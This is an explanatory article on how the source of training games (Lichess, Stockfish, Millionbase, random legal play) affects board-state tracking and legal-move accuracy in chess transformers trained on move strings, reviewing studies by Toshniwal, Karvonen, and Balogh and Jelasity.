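# How the source of chess games shapes board-state tracking in move-string transformers

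## How a transformer learns chess from move strings

A chess language model is a neural network that continues written records of chess games. It is a transformer, the same basic design used in text chatbots, and it processes a game much as they process a sentence. Given the symbols so far, it outputs a probability for every symbol that could come next. It is trained on move strings, which are games written as sequences of moves with no board shown. After training on enough games, the model produces continuations that are mostly legal, and some are decent chess.

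Chess attracts researchers because a move string, unlike ordinary prose, has an exact meaning. A short program can compute the board state, or what stands on each of the 64 squares, from any move string. Researchers can then compare the model's output or internal workings with the true position.

### Notation and tokens

Most of this work uses one of two notations, Portable Game Notation (PGN) or Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation. The *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), which Steven J. Edwards coordinated, describes PGN as designed to be easy for people to read and write and for programs to parse. PGN numbers the moves and names the piece and its destination, so Nf3 is a knight moving to f3. Pawn moves omit the piece letter, as in e4. UCI notation comes from a protocol released in 2000 that chess engines use to exchange moves with the program that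 displays the board. It gives the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so a knight moving from g1 to f3 is written g1f3. A pawn promotion adds a letter for the new piece, as in a7a8q for a queen. It has no symbol for capture, check or castling.

Before a model can process a game's text, a fixed procedure must split it into tokens, which are units from a finite list. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) splits PGN into single characters. Any game can be written with 32 distinct characters, and the model accepts up to 1,023 characters at a time, roughly 92 full moves. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) uses UCI and makes each square name one token. Its list has 77 tokens: the 64 squares, four promotion letters, six piece letters for a special training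 variant, and three markers for the start of a game, its end, and padding. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) uses the same square-based tokenizer.

Here is a short opening in both forms. Each side advances its king's pawn and brings out a knight. White then advances the queen's pawn, and Black makes a small move at the edge of the board.

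| Form | Move string | First tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGN, by character | 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6 | "1", ".", "e", "4", space | 25 |
| UCI, by square | e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 | "e2", "e4", "e7", "e5" | 12 |

PGN and UCI give a model different information. PGN names the moving piece, adds an x for a capture and a + for a check, and inserts an extra letter when two knights could reach the same square (Nge2). A model that predicts PGN characters therefore gets frequent hints about the position, but it must also track the position to write some moves correctly. UCI doesn't mark g1f3 as a knight move, but it lets researchers ask more precise questions about individual pieces. Toshniwal and colleagues preferred UCI because "f1" identifies a single piece, whereas B in PGN could refer to the bishop on f1 or the one on c1. Notation also complicates comparisons between corpora,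 the collections of games that models learn from. If a PGN model and a UCI model behave differently, the games may not be the only cause.

### Next-token training

Write a game as tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n$. At each point the model, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives a probability to the token that actually came next, and training changes the weights so as to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

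over all the games in the corpus. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. One that got 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one that got 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. The weights can start as random numbers, as they did in Karvonen's models, and this sum is then the whole of the instruction. No term in it rewards winning or marks a move as illegal. The model receives no rules and no picture of the board, and it has no search procedure that tries out moves and replies.

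Other chess transformers take the board position as input, whereas a move-string model has to reconstruct it from the moves. The input to the model in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) has one character for each of the 64 squares, followed by the side to move, the castling rights, any possible en passant capture and the move counters. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network with one token per square, each indicating which of the twelve kinds of piece, if any, is there.

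A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a program uses these probabilities to choose moves. The temperature setting controls how it chooses. Near zero, the program takes the most probable token every time (greedy decoding), and at one it samples tokens according to the model's probabilities. Since a move takes several tokens, greedy decoding can occasionally produce a move other than the most probable one.

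### Why the next move depends on the board

Toshniwal and colleagues use the opening above to show what prediction requires. If the next token is "f1", the first half of White's fourth move, the only legal continuations are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. The piece on f1 is a bishop that has not yet moved, and the string contains no mention of it. Its long diagonal opened when the pawn left e2 on move one, but the pawn on g2 still blocks its other diagonal. If a model predicted g1, that would suggest it has the wrong piece on f1, because bishops can't move sideways, while predicting g2 would suggest it isn't tracking the pawn there.

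Small changes earlier in the string change where the bishop can move. If White's knight had gone to e2 instead of f3, the bishop could not move at all. If Black had answered 3.d4 with b7b5 instead of h7h6, the bishop could capture the pawn on b5 but could not reach a6 beyond it. A rule such as "after f1 comes b5 or c4" fits many games but fails in cases like these.

A person looking at a chessboard hardly needs to know the earlier moves, because the position, the side to move and a few rights, such as whether the king may still castle, determine most of what the rules permit. A model with only the move string has to work all of this out from the moves. Toshniwal and colleagues found that restricting attention to the 50 most recent tokens, about 25 plies (single moves by one player), lowered the rate of legal destination squares from 92.9% to 86.0% for a model trained on 50,000 games. The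 loss was smaller with 200,000 games, so more data made up for part of the missing history.

The same researchers also tested whether the model could predict where a piece is now, instead of where it will go. In some training runs, they inserted the piece letter before a random share of the moves, so that g1f3 sometimes appeared as Ng1f3. At test time, they removed the letters from the game and placed one at the end. If an "N" follows our six plies, the model should predict a square from which a white knight can move, so f3 and b1 are both correct. This method needs no extra model components, but it adds a little board information to the training text.

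### Activations and the linear probe

A more direct method is to examine the model's internal activations. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the current token's list with information from earlier tokens and adds the result to the list. These intermediate numbers are the activations. Karvonen's two models have 8 and 16 layers and lists of 512 numbers, while those of Balogh and Jelasity have 12 layers and lists of 768 numbers. After the last layer, a final step converts the list into probabilities for the next token. If the model computes the board position, the activations should contain some trace of it, but the training objective does not determine where or in what form.

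A linear probe is a simple classifier that searches for that trace in the activations. It assigns each square to one of 13 classes: empty, or one of six types of piece belonging to either side. Karvonen's probe for square $i$ at layer $l$ computes $P_{i,l} = \mathrm{softmax}(A_l W_{i,l})$, where $A_l$ is the list of 512 activations, $W_{i,l}$ is a table of 512 by 13 weights, and the softmax turns 13 sums into 13 probabilities. Karvonen fitted these weights on 10,000 games outside the model's training set, leaving the model itself unchanged, and scored the probes on another 10,000. White's moves and Black's moves had separate sets of probes, because the activations encode pieces as "mine" and "yours" more readily than as white and black. The probe is deliberately simple so that it cannot work out the position on its own. The position is not a linear function of the move string, so a high score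 is evidence that the model has computed it. A probe's accuracy cannot show whether the model then uses the position to choose a move.

### From GPT-2 to purpose-built models

Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*, a post of January 2020, describes an early attempt to get GPT-2, OpenAI's general text generator, to play chess. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, suggested the idea to the writer Gwern Branwen, who had been training GPT-2 to write poems. Branwen passed it to a collaborator, Shawn Presser, who had a playable version within a week. The model handled openings well but played poorly in unfamiliar positions. Against Alexander, who plays once every couple of years, it gave the standard reply to something that only resembled a standard opening, and lost its queen. Branwen attributed much of the difficulty to the input, which required the model to reconstruct the state of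 the game from its history every time.

Later that year, in *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) took a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 already trained on web text and fine-tuned it on PGN games. Their abstract gives 2.8 million games, although the two collections they describe add up to about 2.2 million. About 10% of the model's moves were illegal, and a chess library filtered these out in live play. They acknowledge that a much cruder statistical chain of moves might also convince a casual observer. Their checks, such as whether the higher-rated player tended to win the generated games, could do little to rule this out.

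In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues shifted the main question from how well a model plays chess to how well it keeps track of the pieces. They trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture from scratch, using only chess games. The team also proposed chess as a general test of whether language models follow the state of the world that a text describes.

In 2024, Karvonen studied both the playing strength and the internal representations of character-level models. Playing strength is expressed as a rating estimated from game results. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. The chess site Lichess uses a related system, Glicko-2, which also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. Ratings from different pools of players are not exactly comparable. Karvonen's larger model scored 64% against the weakest level of the engine Stockfish, which Karvonen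 puts at about 1300 Elo. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating about 100 points above Stockfish's. Memorised games cannot account for this result, because in a random sample of 100 of the model's games, every game had reached a move sequence absent from the training data by the tenth full move.

Karvonen was also responding to an earlier result with Othello. Li and colleagues had trained one transformer on 16 million randomly generated games and another on 132,921 games between people. Researchers in follow-up work could read and edit the first model's representation of the board, but had poor results with the second. The two sets of games differed in both size and source. Karvonen suspected that the human set was too small, and so trained on 16 million human chess games.

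The kind of games probably matters too. If every move in a corpus is chosen at random from the legal ones, a model that fits the games perfectly gives each legal move the same probability and every other move none, so its predictions reflect only the rules of chess. People do not choose their moves at random. In the opening above, the bishop on f1 can legally go to a6, but Black's pawn on b7 would take it for nothing. A collection of good games will therefore hardly ever contain that move, and it will never contain f1g1, which is illegal. Balogh and Jelasity observe that next-token training on strong games does not let a model tell illegal moves from bad ones. Strong games also contain patterns that random ones lack, such as plans, habits and differences in skill, and these help to predict the next token. Any property of a trained model could therefore come from the rules of chess or from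 the people or programs whose games it was trained on.

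## What human, engine and random game collections contain

Every game in a corpus records two players choosing moves, so a corpus is a sample from some way of choosing them. Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the players behind a corpus choose move $a$ after the move string $s$. A game $a_1, \dots, a_n$ then appears with probability

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

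For random legal games, $\pi$ gives every legal move the same probability. For a human corpus, $\pi$ averages over many people with different habits. The choice of $\pi$ determines how predictable the next move is in a given position and, because move probabilities multiply over a game, which positions appear at all.

Random play rarely produces standard human openings. The first five plies of the opening used earlier, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4, are the Scotch Game. The side to move has 20, 20, 29, 29 and 27 legal moves at the five steps, so random play produces this sequence about once in 9 million games, or about once in a corpus of 10 million. Random games also soon reach positions that two people trying to win would almost never reach.

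### Size, strength, coverage and variety

Descriptions of a corpus as "large" or "high-quality" run together four properties that can change separately. Size is the number of games or plies. Strength is how good the moves are, which researchers usually infer from the players' ratings. Coverage concerns which positions occur and how often. Variety concerns a single position, and how widely the players' choices spread there. One measure of it is the entropy

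$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

which is zero if everyone plays the same move and $\log k$ if $k$ moves are equally likely. After 3.d4 h6 in the example, White has 36 legal moves, and random play gives an entropy of $\log 36$, or about 3.6. If strong players divided their choices evenly among four moves, it would be about 1.4.

Doubling a corpus with more games from the same players does not change its strength or variety, and it adds coverage slowly because rare moves stay rare. An engine that always gives the same reply in a position has no variety, but starting it from thousands of random positions could produce very wide coverage. A corpus of mixed strength can show variety even if each player is consistent, because beginners and experts often prefer different moves.

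Random games have the weakest play and the greatest variety, and they reach different kinds of positions from human games. Switching from a human corpus to a random one therefore changes all three properties at once, even if the number of games stays the same.

### Where the games come from

Millionbase is a free collection of nearly 2.9 million human games. Toshniwal and colleagues removed duplicates, very short games and games longer than 150 plies, which left about 2.5 million. Balogh and Jelasity use 500,000 games from the collection. Both teams describe the games as high quality, but neither gives the players' ratings to support this.

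Lichess publishes the games played on its site, and Karvonen downloaded about 16 million of them. The set has no rating filter, according to *chess llms*, the model card for Karvonen's released models. But the average rating is 1690 and most games fall between 1550 and 1900, so beginners and masters make up a small part of the set. Lichess ratings appear to run a few hundred points above those on other sites, as Karvonen noted in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), a blog post that preceded the paper.

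Karvonen generated the third collection with Stockfish. The engine plays White at about 3200 Elo, far above any human, and Black at settings from 1300 to 3200, so only White's moves are reliably superhuman. White presumably wins most of these games, so positions where White is worse would be scarce. The blog post gives the size as 5 million games, but Balogh and Jelasity, who reuse the set, count 7,946,149 after removing long games.

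Balogh and Jelasity also use three sets of random legal games, with 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games. Play continues until checkmate, stalemate, repetition or insufficient material ends the game. Balogh and Jelasity exclude games longer than 150 plies (75 full moves) from every corpus, so the random sets keep only games that finished within that limit. Moves that lead to an early finish are therefore somewhat more common in these sets than they would be if every legal move were equally likely to be chosen.

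### What the statistics show

Balogh and Jelasity give the following figures for the six corpora. To get the perplexities, they trained models on each corpus by next-token prediction and tested them on 15,000 unseen games.

| Corpus | Games | Plies | Mean plies per game | Games ended early | Test perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess | 16,216,625 | 1,138 million | 70.2 | 70.22% | 2.16 |
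| Stockfish | 7,946,149 | 642 million | 80.7 | none | 2.38 |
| Millionbase | 500,000 | 37 million | 74.9 | 94.37% | 3.13 |
| Random, large | 10 million | 969 million | 96.9 | none | 5.76 |
| Random, medium | 2 million | 194 million | 96.9 | none | 5.71 |
| Random, small | 500,000 | 48 million | 96.8 | none | 5.95 |

The large random corpus falls between the Stockfish and Lichess corpora in number of plies, and the small random corpus is fairly close to the Millionbase sample. This allows fairly even comparisons between random and purposeful play. Comparing strong human play (Millionbase) with mixed human play (Lichess) is harder because the Lichess corpus has about 30 times as many plies, so any difference between models trained on the two may come from size alone.

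Only the human games end early, because people resign lost games, agree to draws and occasionally run out of time. The engine and random games all continue to checkmate or another ending that the rules impose. In the training text, an early ending puts the end-of-game marker after a position in which play could have continued, usually just after a blunder. It also removes the last phase of the game. Only about 28,000 games in the Millionbase sample reach an ending imposed by the rules, compared with about 4.8 million in the Lichess corpus. But Balogh and Jelasity found that early endings had little effect on how well the models followed the rules.

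Perplexity is the exponential of the average training loss per token, $\exp(L/N)$, where $L$ is the total loss over $N$ tokens. A perplexity of 2.16 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.16 equally likely tokens. A ply in UCI notation nearly always takes two tokens, so squaring the perplexity gives a rough value per ply: 4.7 for Lichess, 5.6 for Stockfish, 9.8 for Millionbase and 33 for the large random corpus.

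Two quantities contribute to it. With $H(\pi)$ as the average entropy of the next token in the games themselves,

$$\log(\text{perplexity}) = H(\pi) + D(\pi \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. No amount of training can reduce the first term. The second depends on the model, the number of games and the length of training.

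For random games, nearly all of the perplexity appears to come from the first term. A twentyfold increase in the number of games lowers the perplexity only from 5.95 to 5.76, as expected if the models were already close to the limit that random choice imposes. The wide gap between random games and all the others is therefore good evidence that random games are more varied.

The Millionbase perplexity of 3.13 is harder to interpret. Toshniwal and colleagues trained on the same collection and measured perplexity per ply, which fell from 23.6 with 15,000 games to 11.6 with 50,000 and 7.7 with 200,000. The players were the same throughout, so the whole decline came from improvement in the model. Balogh and Jelasity used more than 200,000 games, but their figure, squared for comparison, is still worse at about 9.8. The reason is probably that they trained their model less. Toshniwal and colleagues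 went through their games up to ten times and adjusted the weights after every 60 games, for up to 33,000 adjustments. Balogh and Jelasity went through theirs three times and adjusted the weights after every 512, for about 2,900 adjustments. Their perplexity is therefore weak evidence of how predictable strong players are.

The smaller gap between Lichess and Stockfish has a similar weakness, because the Lichess model was trained on twice as many games. The Lichess games are also shorter, so the opening moves, which are the easiest to predict, make up more of the text. It is unclear whether people rated about 1,700 are more predictable than Stockfish.

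Perplexity does not measure playing strength either. A corpus that repeated one badly played game a million times would bring it close to 1. It also does not measure coverage, because the test games come from the same kind of play as the training games and contain few positions that are unusual for that kind of play. It is also a poor guide to how well a model has learned the rules. The medium and large random corpora produce nearly equal perplexities, but the model trained on the larger one makes about a sixth as many illegal moves on its test games.

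### One architecture, six corpora, four objectives

Balogh and Jelasity carried out the most systematic comparison of these corpora. They trained 24 models, one for each combination of the six corpora and four training objectives. Each model follows the GPT-2 design and has 86 million parameters. They trained all the models with the same settings for three epochs, or passes through the corpus. They later trained another 24 models with the newer LLaMA design and reached the same main conclusions.

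Because the number of epochs is fixed, models with larger corpora also train for longer. A model trained on 500,000 games receives about 2,900 weight updates, while the one trained on Lichess receives about 95,000. Where a larger corpus helps, the benefit could therefore come from more games, longer training, or both.

One of the four objectives is ordinary next-token training. Another, the probability distribution objective, uses all the legal moves as the target instead of the move played. Each move takes two tokens. The target for the first token gives equal probability to every square holding a piece that can move. The target for the second gives equal probability to every square that the piece on the first square can legally reach. After 3.d4 h6, White has 13 movable pieces, so each of their squares receives 1/13. If the first token is "f1", each of the bishop's five destinations receives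 1/5, including a6, which loses the bishop.

Ordinary training on purposeful games gives the model no comparable information about a6. Suppose that the corpus contains many games with this position and that White never plays the bishop to a6, which is a bad move, or to g1, which is illegal. If the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to either square, its loss rises by about 0.001 each time that bishop moves to a different square. The increase is the same for both squares and would differ only if a game in the corpus contained the bad move. The model could still learn the distinction indirectly, from positions in which a bishop's long diagonal move is good, but learning it would not lower the loss for this position. Toshniwal and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why their model had difficulty listing all the legal moves rather than naming one.

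The all-legal-moves objective requires running a chess program over the games to calculate the targets, so the model no longer learns from move strings alone. But it separates two of the four properties, because the players' choices still determine which positions appear but no longer determine what the model should predict there. Differences between corpora under this objective therefore come from coverage and size, not from variety within a position.

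The perplexities show how much next-token prediction depends on players' preferences. On Lichess games, perplexity rises from 2.16 under ordinary training to 5.92 under the all-legal-moves objective, because a model trained on that objective does not favour the moves people like to play. On the large random corpus, it rises only from 5.76 to 6.24. This small increase may occur because the training target weights moves differently from random play. In the example, random play gives each of White's 36 moves a probability of 1/36. The target gives the rook on h1, which has one legal move, the same total probability as the bishop, which has five. The rook's move receives 1/13 and each bishop move 1/65.

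Each of the remaining two objectives adds a joint probe to one of the others. During training, a linear probe reads the board state from the model's last layer, and the loss adds the probe's errors to the model's, so the model has the true position as an extra target after every completed move. Balogh and Jelasity froze the models trained without a joint probe, then fitted a probe to each on 50,000 games from its training corpus. This difference affects any comparison of probe accuracy, because a joint probe can alter the activations it reads.

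### Stockfish games against Lichess games

Before that study, Karvonen had trained two models, each with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, one on the Stockfish games and one on the Lichess games, in the hope that superhuman play would be better training material than human play. Each model processed 60 billion characters of PGN text. Judging by the file sizes on the model card, that was about 13 passes through the Stockfish games and about nine through the Lichess games.

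In an online forum, Karvonen said that the model trained only on Stockfish games played 100 to 200 Elo points higher. By the Elo formula, that difference gives the stronger model an expected score of 64% to 76% against the other. Karvonen gave two caveats. First, the tests used Stockfish as the opponent, which favours a model trained on Stockfish games, especially as those games include opponents about as weak as Stockfish's lowest level. Second, the Stockfish set contained a small percentage of games between Stockfish and a program that moves at random. Karvonen had added these hoping to improve the model's play, and thought they probably also made it more robust.

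Some of the Stockfish model's advantage may therefore come from the range of positions in its training games rather than the strength of the play. Games against a random mover reach positions that two competent players would avoid, and they include strong replies in those positions. This may have helped the Stockfish model whenever it or its opponent made a strange move. A fairer test would use opponents from outside both corpora and a Stockfish training set without the random mover. Karvonen said that there had not yet been a detailed comparison of the two models' abilities.

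The model trained on Stockfish games remained far weaker than Stockfish. The blog post reports that a model trained on 5 million games, the size it gives for the Stockfish set, reached about 1300 Elo after a day of training. White plays at 3200 Elo in that set. Stockfish chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations, but the move string records only the chosen moves. A small model that doesn't search has to predict those moves from patterns in the position, so the best moves in a stronger corpus can be harder to imitate.

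Karvonen also trained on filtered and combined sets. *chess llms* lists a Lichess set restricted to games with White rated above 1800, and an even mixture of those games and Stockfish games. Another version places the result before each Lichess game, so that a user can later prompt the model with a win for White. The results table in the blog post covers only the two unmixed sources, so it does not show whether mixing them helps. The 1800 threshold follows OpenAI's practice. The company's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games only from players rated 1800 or higher, with the moves they played rather than the best moves available.

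## Legal-move rates and what they leave out

The usual test of whether a model has learned the rules of chess is to count its legal moves. Take $N$ positions from games outside the training set, let the model choose a move $m(s_i)$ after each move string $s_i$, and write $W(s_i)$ for the set of moves that the rules allow there. The legal-move rate is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,m(s_i) \in W(s_i)\,]$$

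where each term is 1 for a legal move and 0 for an illegal one.

Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every valid move string that still allows one. A model can be sound even if it gives every other legal move a probability of zero. Completeness requires the model to treat every legal move as possible. According to earlier theoretical work they cite, no method can guarantee both from examples alone, even for languages much simpler than chess, but soundness by itself is attainable under reasonable assumptions.

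Training on strong players' games makes it easier for a model to name a legal move but harder for it to learn the full list of legal moves. After 3.d4 h6 in the example opening, White has 36 legal moves. Suppose that strong players choose one of them 40% of the time. A model trained on their games can estimate probabilities poorly and still pick a legal move, because an illegal move would need an estimate above 40% to rank first. In random games, each legal move has a probability of about 2.8%, so a small overestimate can rank an illegal move first. But random games also contain examples of all 36 moves, including bad ones that strong players rarely make.

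### Asking about one piece at a time

Toshniwal and colleagues tested both abilities by giving the model the first 51 to 100 plies of an unseen game, followed by the square of one piece. They took the most probable next token as the model's prediction of where that piece would go. They used 1,000 such positions and never prompted with a pawn's square. In one version of the test, the piece was the one the player moved next. In the other, it was a different piece, chosen at random from those with a legal move.

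For each version, the table gives the share of first answers that were legal, then the R-precision. If a piece has $R$ legal destinations, R-precision is the share of the model's $R$ most probable squares that are legal. The bishop on f1 has five legal destinations, so a model whose top five squares were e2, d3, c4, b5 and the blocked g2 would score 80%.

| Training games | Piece the player moved: first answer legal | R-precision | Another movable piece: first answer legal | R-precision |
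|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.5% | 57.7% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 80.6% | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 85.6% | 91.9% | 83.8% |

The model trained on 200,000 games nearly always gives a legal first answer for the piece that the player moved, but about one in seven of the squares it ranks highly is illegal. It makes over three times as many errors when asked about another piece.

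Losing track of the pieces explains few of the errors that remain after training on 200,000 games. In the variant with occasional piece letters in its training text, the researchers could ask where a piece of a given type stood. After 200,000 games, the model answered correctly every time for the type that moved next and 99.6% of the time for another type. The errors of the ordinary model, trained without these letters, also support this conclusion. Errors that suggest it was tracking the wrong piece, such as moving a bishop sideways, fell from 168 with 15,000 training games to one with 200,000. Errors that depend on several pieces fell more slowly. Moves through a blocking piece fell from 48 to 10, and moves that left the player's own king in check fell from 40 to 12.

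When asked to move a piece other than the one the player had moved, the model trained on 200,000 games moved through a blocking piece 26 times and left its king in check 49 times. Toshniwal and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that choosing the piece at random picks kings more often (318 times instead of 130), and kings easily step onto attacked squares. This can't be the only cause, because the error rate also rises for the same type of piece. When the king was not in check, the model moved it onto an attacked square in 4 of 101 cases where the player had moved the king and in 31 of 296 where the player had moved something else. Rooks ran into other pieces in 3 of 355 cases where the player had moved the rook and in 17 of 267 where the player had not.

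These figures fit better with another explanation, that a piece the player left alone often has no sensible move. In one position, Black's king is in check and the queen on c8 can legally move only to c7, where White can take it. The model answered c6. People rarely play such moves, so the model gets little training from their games in recognizing when one is the piece's only legal move.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes models trained only on games in which neither king is ever in check, which made up 9.1% of the original corpus. The models were then tested at the first check in other games, where one legal reply may be to block the check with another piece. A model with 9.7 million parameters gave such a block more probability than an unsafe move by the same piece in 77.2% of comparisons. Choosing whichever move is more common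 would have been right in 56.1%. Training on games without checks had therefore taught the model something about protecting its king.

### Legal-move rates by corpus

Models trained on millions of games have legal-move rates close to 100%. After training on 16 million Lichess games, Karvonen's 8-layer model had a rate of 99.6% and the 16-layer model 99.8%. In a separate test on 5,000 positions, sampling at a temperature of one gave 99.8% and 99.9%. Sampling picks unlikely moves more often, so the slightly higher rates probably mean only that these positions were easier.

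Balogh and Jelasity measured the legal-move rate for all six of their corpora, testing each model on 10,000 unseen games. The middle column below gives their results under next-token training. The last column is calculated from those rates and each corpus's mean game length, assuming that errors are independent.

| Corpus | Legal-move rate | Games with no illegal move, if errors are independent |
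|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 games | 96.34% | 3% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 games | 96.40% | 6% |
| Random, 2 million games | 99.14% | 43% |
| Stockfish, 7.9 million games | 99.77% | 83% |
| Lichess, 16.2 million games | 99.85% | 90% |
| Random, 10 million games | 99.86% | 87% |

The two smallest corpora have the same number of games and almost the same illegal-move rates. Lichess and the largest random corpus, which have roughly similar numbers of plies, also have nearly equal rates. The rates differ much more with corpus size. Among the random corpora, the illegal-move rate falls from 3.66% with 500,000 games to 0.86% with 2 million and 0.14% with 10 million, although the models with more games also trained for longer.

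Each model was tested on games of the kind it was trained on, so equal legal-move rates don't show that random and human games teach the rules equally well. Human games begin with familiar openings, in which a model can produce a legal move from memory. Random games reach unfamiliar positions within a few moves, and every legal move is equally likely. The model trained on random games therefore probably had the harder test, and it may know the rules better than the other model despite their equal rates.

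The 96.40% for Millionbase is also lower than the 97.7% that Toshniwal and colleagues obtained with fewer games from the same collection, but their prompt supplied the first half of the move and left out pawns, and they trained for longer.

Training on all the legal moves, instead of only the one played, raises the legal-move rate from 99.85% to 99.98% for Lichess and from 99.77% to 99.91% for Stockfish. It makes no real difference for the largest random corpus (99.86% and 99.85%). This is expected if the model can already learn which moves are legal from random play, while human and engine play leave out part of that information.

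### From moves to whole games

A per-move legality rate can make a model look more reliable than it is over a whole game. If each move is legal with probability $R$, independently of the others, the probability of playing $n$ plies without an illegal move is $R^n$. This gives $0.9985^{70} \approx 0.90$ for Lichess and $0.964^{75} \approx 0.06$ for Millionbase, even though their per-move rates differ by less than four percentage points.

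Errors are unlikely to be independent. Some games contain many checks and blocked lines, and others hardly any. If $p$ is a game's own error rate and varies from game to game, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^n\right] \ge \left(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\right)^n$$

so the simple calculation gives too few clean games. Suppose that the Millionbase model made no errors in half of its games and erred on 7.2% of moves in the rest. Its average would still be 3.6%, but about 50% of its games would be clean, not 6%.

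A more direct method is to let the model continue a game and count its moves before the first illegal one. Stöckl (2021) did this in *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess*, using versions of GPT-2 pretrained on web text and fine-tuned on about 100,000, 577,000 or 2.2 million Lichess games. The program sampled each token from the most probable tokens that together made up 92% of the probability. After ten moves from a real game, models trained on more games played legally for longer, while model size made little difference. After ten random moves, all the models averaged only a few legal moves.

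Stöckl also found that the standard measures of a language model improved fastest in the models that were worst at following the rules. These models were trained on the fewest games, and they showed the fastest fall in perplexity and the fastest rise in next-token accuracy. They saw the same games again sooner during training, so they may have been memorising them. The test samples were small, with 25 continuations from standard openings and 100 from each of the other two kinds of position, but the effect of corpus size appeared in all three.

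### When a model plays both sides

Balogh and Jelasity ran a similar test on their own models. They gave each model 1,000 ten-move openings from its training games and let it continue alone, always taking the most probable token, until the game finished or the model failed. The table gives the share of continuations that failed.

| Corpus | Next-token training | All-legal-moves training |
|---|---|---|
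| Random, 500,000 games | 0.616 | 0.947 |
| Random, 2 million games | 0.563 | 0.966 |
| Random, 10 million games | 0.263 | 0.921 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 games | 0.762 | 0.935 |
| Stockfish, 7.9 million games | 0.316 | 0.936 |
| Lichess, 16.2 million games | 0.427 | 0.916 |

Under next-token training, the Millionbase model completes about 24% of its continuations without an illegal move, compared with the 6% predicted by the simple calculation. Errors that cluster in some games would raise the completion rate in this way. The Lichess model does worse than predicted, completing 57% rather than about 90%. Clustering would raise this rate too, so something else must be lowering it.

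The answer depends partly on what counts as a failure. Balogh and Jelasity count three things: illegal moves, tokens that do not form a move at all, such as e8q, and false endings, where the model outputs an end-of-game marker although play could continue. They do not break down the failures in games that a model plays alone, but they do for a similar test in which a program replaced any illegal choice for White with a legal one. In that test, the Lichess model failed in 28.7% of games, with false endings accounting for 21.2 percentage points and illegal moves for 3.0. For the Millionbase model, illegal moves were far more common than false endings, at 48.4 points compared with 2.9.

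Most of the Lichess model's failures therefore come from ending the game too soon. The model may partly be imitating the resignations in its corpus, but the Stockfish games contain no resignations, and false endings still account for 13.6 points of the Stockfish model's 19.0-point failure rate.

The Lichess model trained on all the legal moves has a legal-move rate of 99.98% on test games, which would leave about 99% of 70-ply games free of errors. But when it generates its own continuations, it fails in 92% of them. Its training target gives equal probability to every movable piece, so its top choice is close to arbitrary and its games probably lead to positions that people never reach. The games are also long, running for about 120 plies after the opening in the related test. Balogh and Jelasity found that such models suddenly become unreliable beyond 150 plies, the length of the longest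 games in the training set.

In a legal-move test, the model predicts the next move after a sequence of someone else's moves, which keeps the positions similar to those in its training data. A model can therefore score very high and still fail often when it has to continue from its own moves. Next-token training on human games partly avoids this problem because the most probable moves lead back to positions like those in the corpus.

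### How many of the legal moves the model considers

To measure completeness, Balogh and Jelasity compare the legal moves with the moves to which the model gives a probability of at least 1%. Write $W_M(s)$ for this second set. The overlap is

$$\mathrm{IoU}(s) = \frac{|W(s) \cap W_M(s)|}{|W(s) \cup W_M(s)|}$$

which is the number of moves in both sets divided by the number in either. It equals 1 if the sets are identical. With 36 legal moves, a model that gives at least 1% to seven of them and to no illegal move scores 7/36, or 0.19. One that includes 35 legal moves and three illegal ones scores 35/39, or 0.90. The first model would never play an illegal move from its list and still gets by far the lower score.

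On 15,000 unseen games, models trained on random play had clearly higher overlap than models trained on human or engine play. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that next-token models learn inconsistent and possibly fragmented rules from purposeful games. But successful imitation would also produce low overlap. If strong players choose only seven of the 36 moves more than 1% of the time, a model that reproduced their habits exactly would score 0.19, however well it had learned the rules. The measure cannot show whether a model gives a move low probability because the move is illegal or because it is bad.

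Training on all the legal moves removes that ambiguity, and the overlap for the human and engine corpora then rises at every stage of the game. A model can therefore learn most of the legal moves from positions in purposeful games if the training target includes them. R-precision is a fairer test of an ordinary next-token model because it uses the order of the moves and needs no threshold. The scores of about 85% in the prompt tests suggest that such models rank some illegal moves above legal ones that people seldom play.

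### Recognising the end of a game

A legal-move rate does not cover checkmate and stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move and the only correct continuation is the end-of-game marker. These positions are demanding because the model has to rule out every move, whereas in other positions it only has to find one legal move.

Balogh and Jelasity tested this on 10,000 unseen games ending in checkmate and 1,000 ending in stalemate. A game counted as correct only if the model predicted the marker after the last move and not before. The model trained on 10 million random games succeeded in 68% of games, the Lichess model in 31% and the Stockfish model in 25%. The Millionbase model came last with 4%, compared with 19% for the model trained on the same number of random games.

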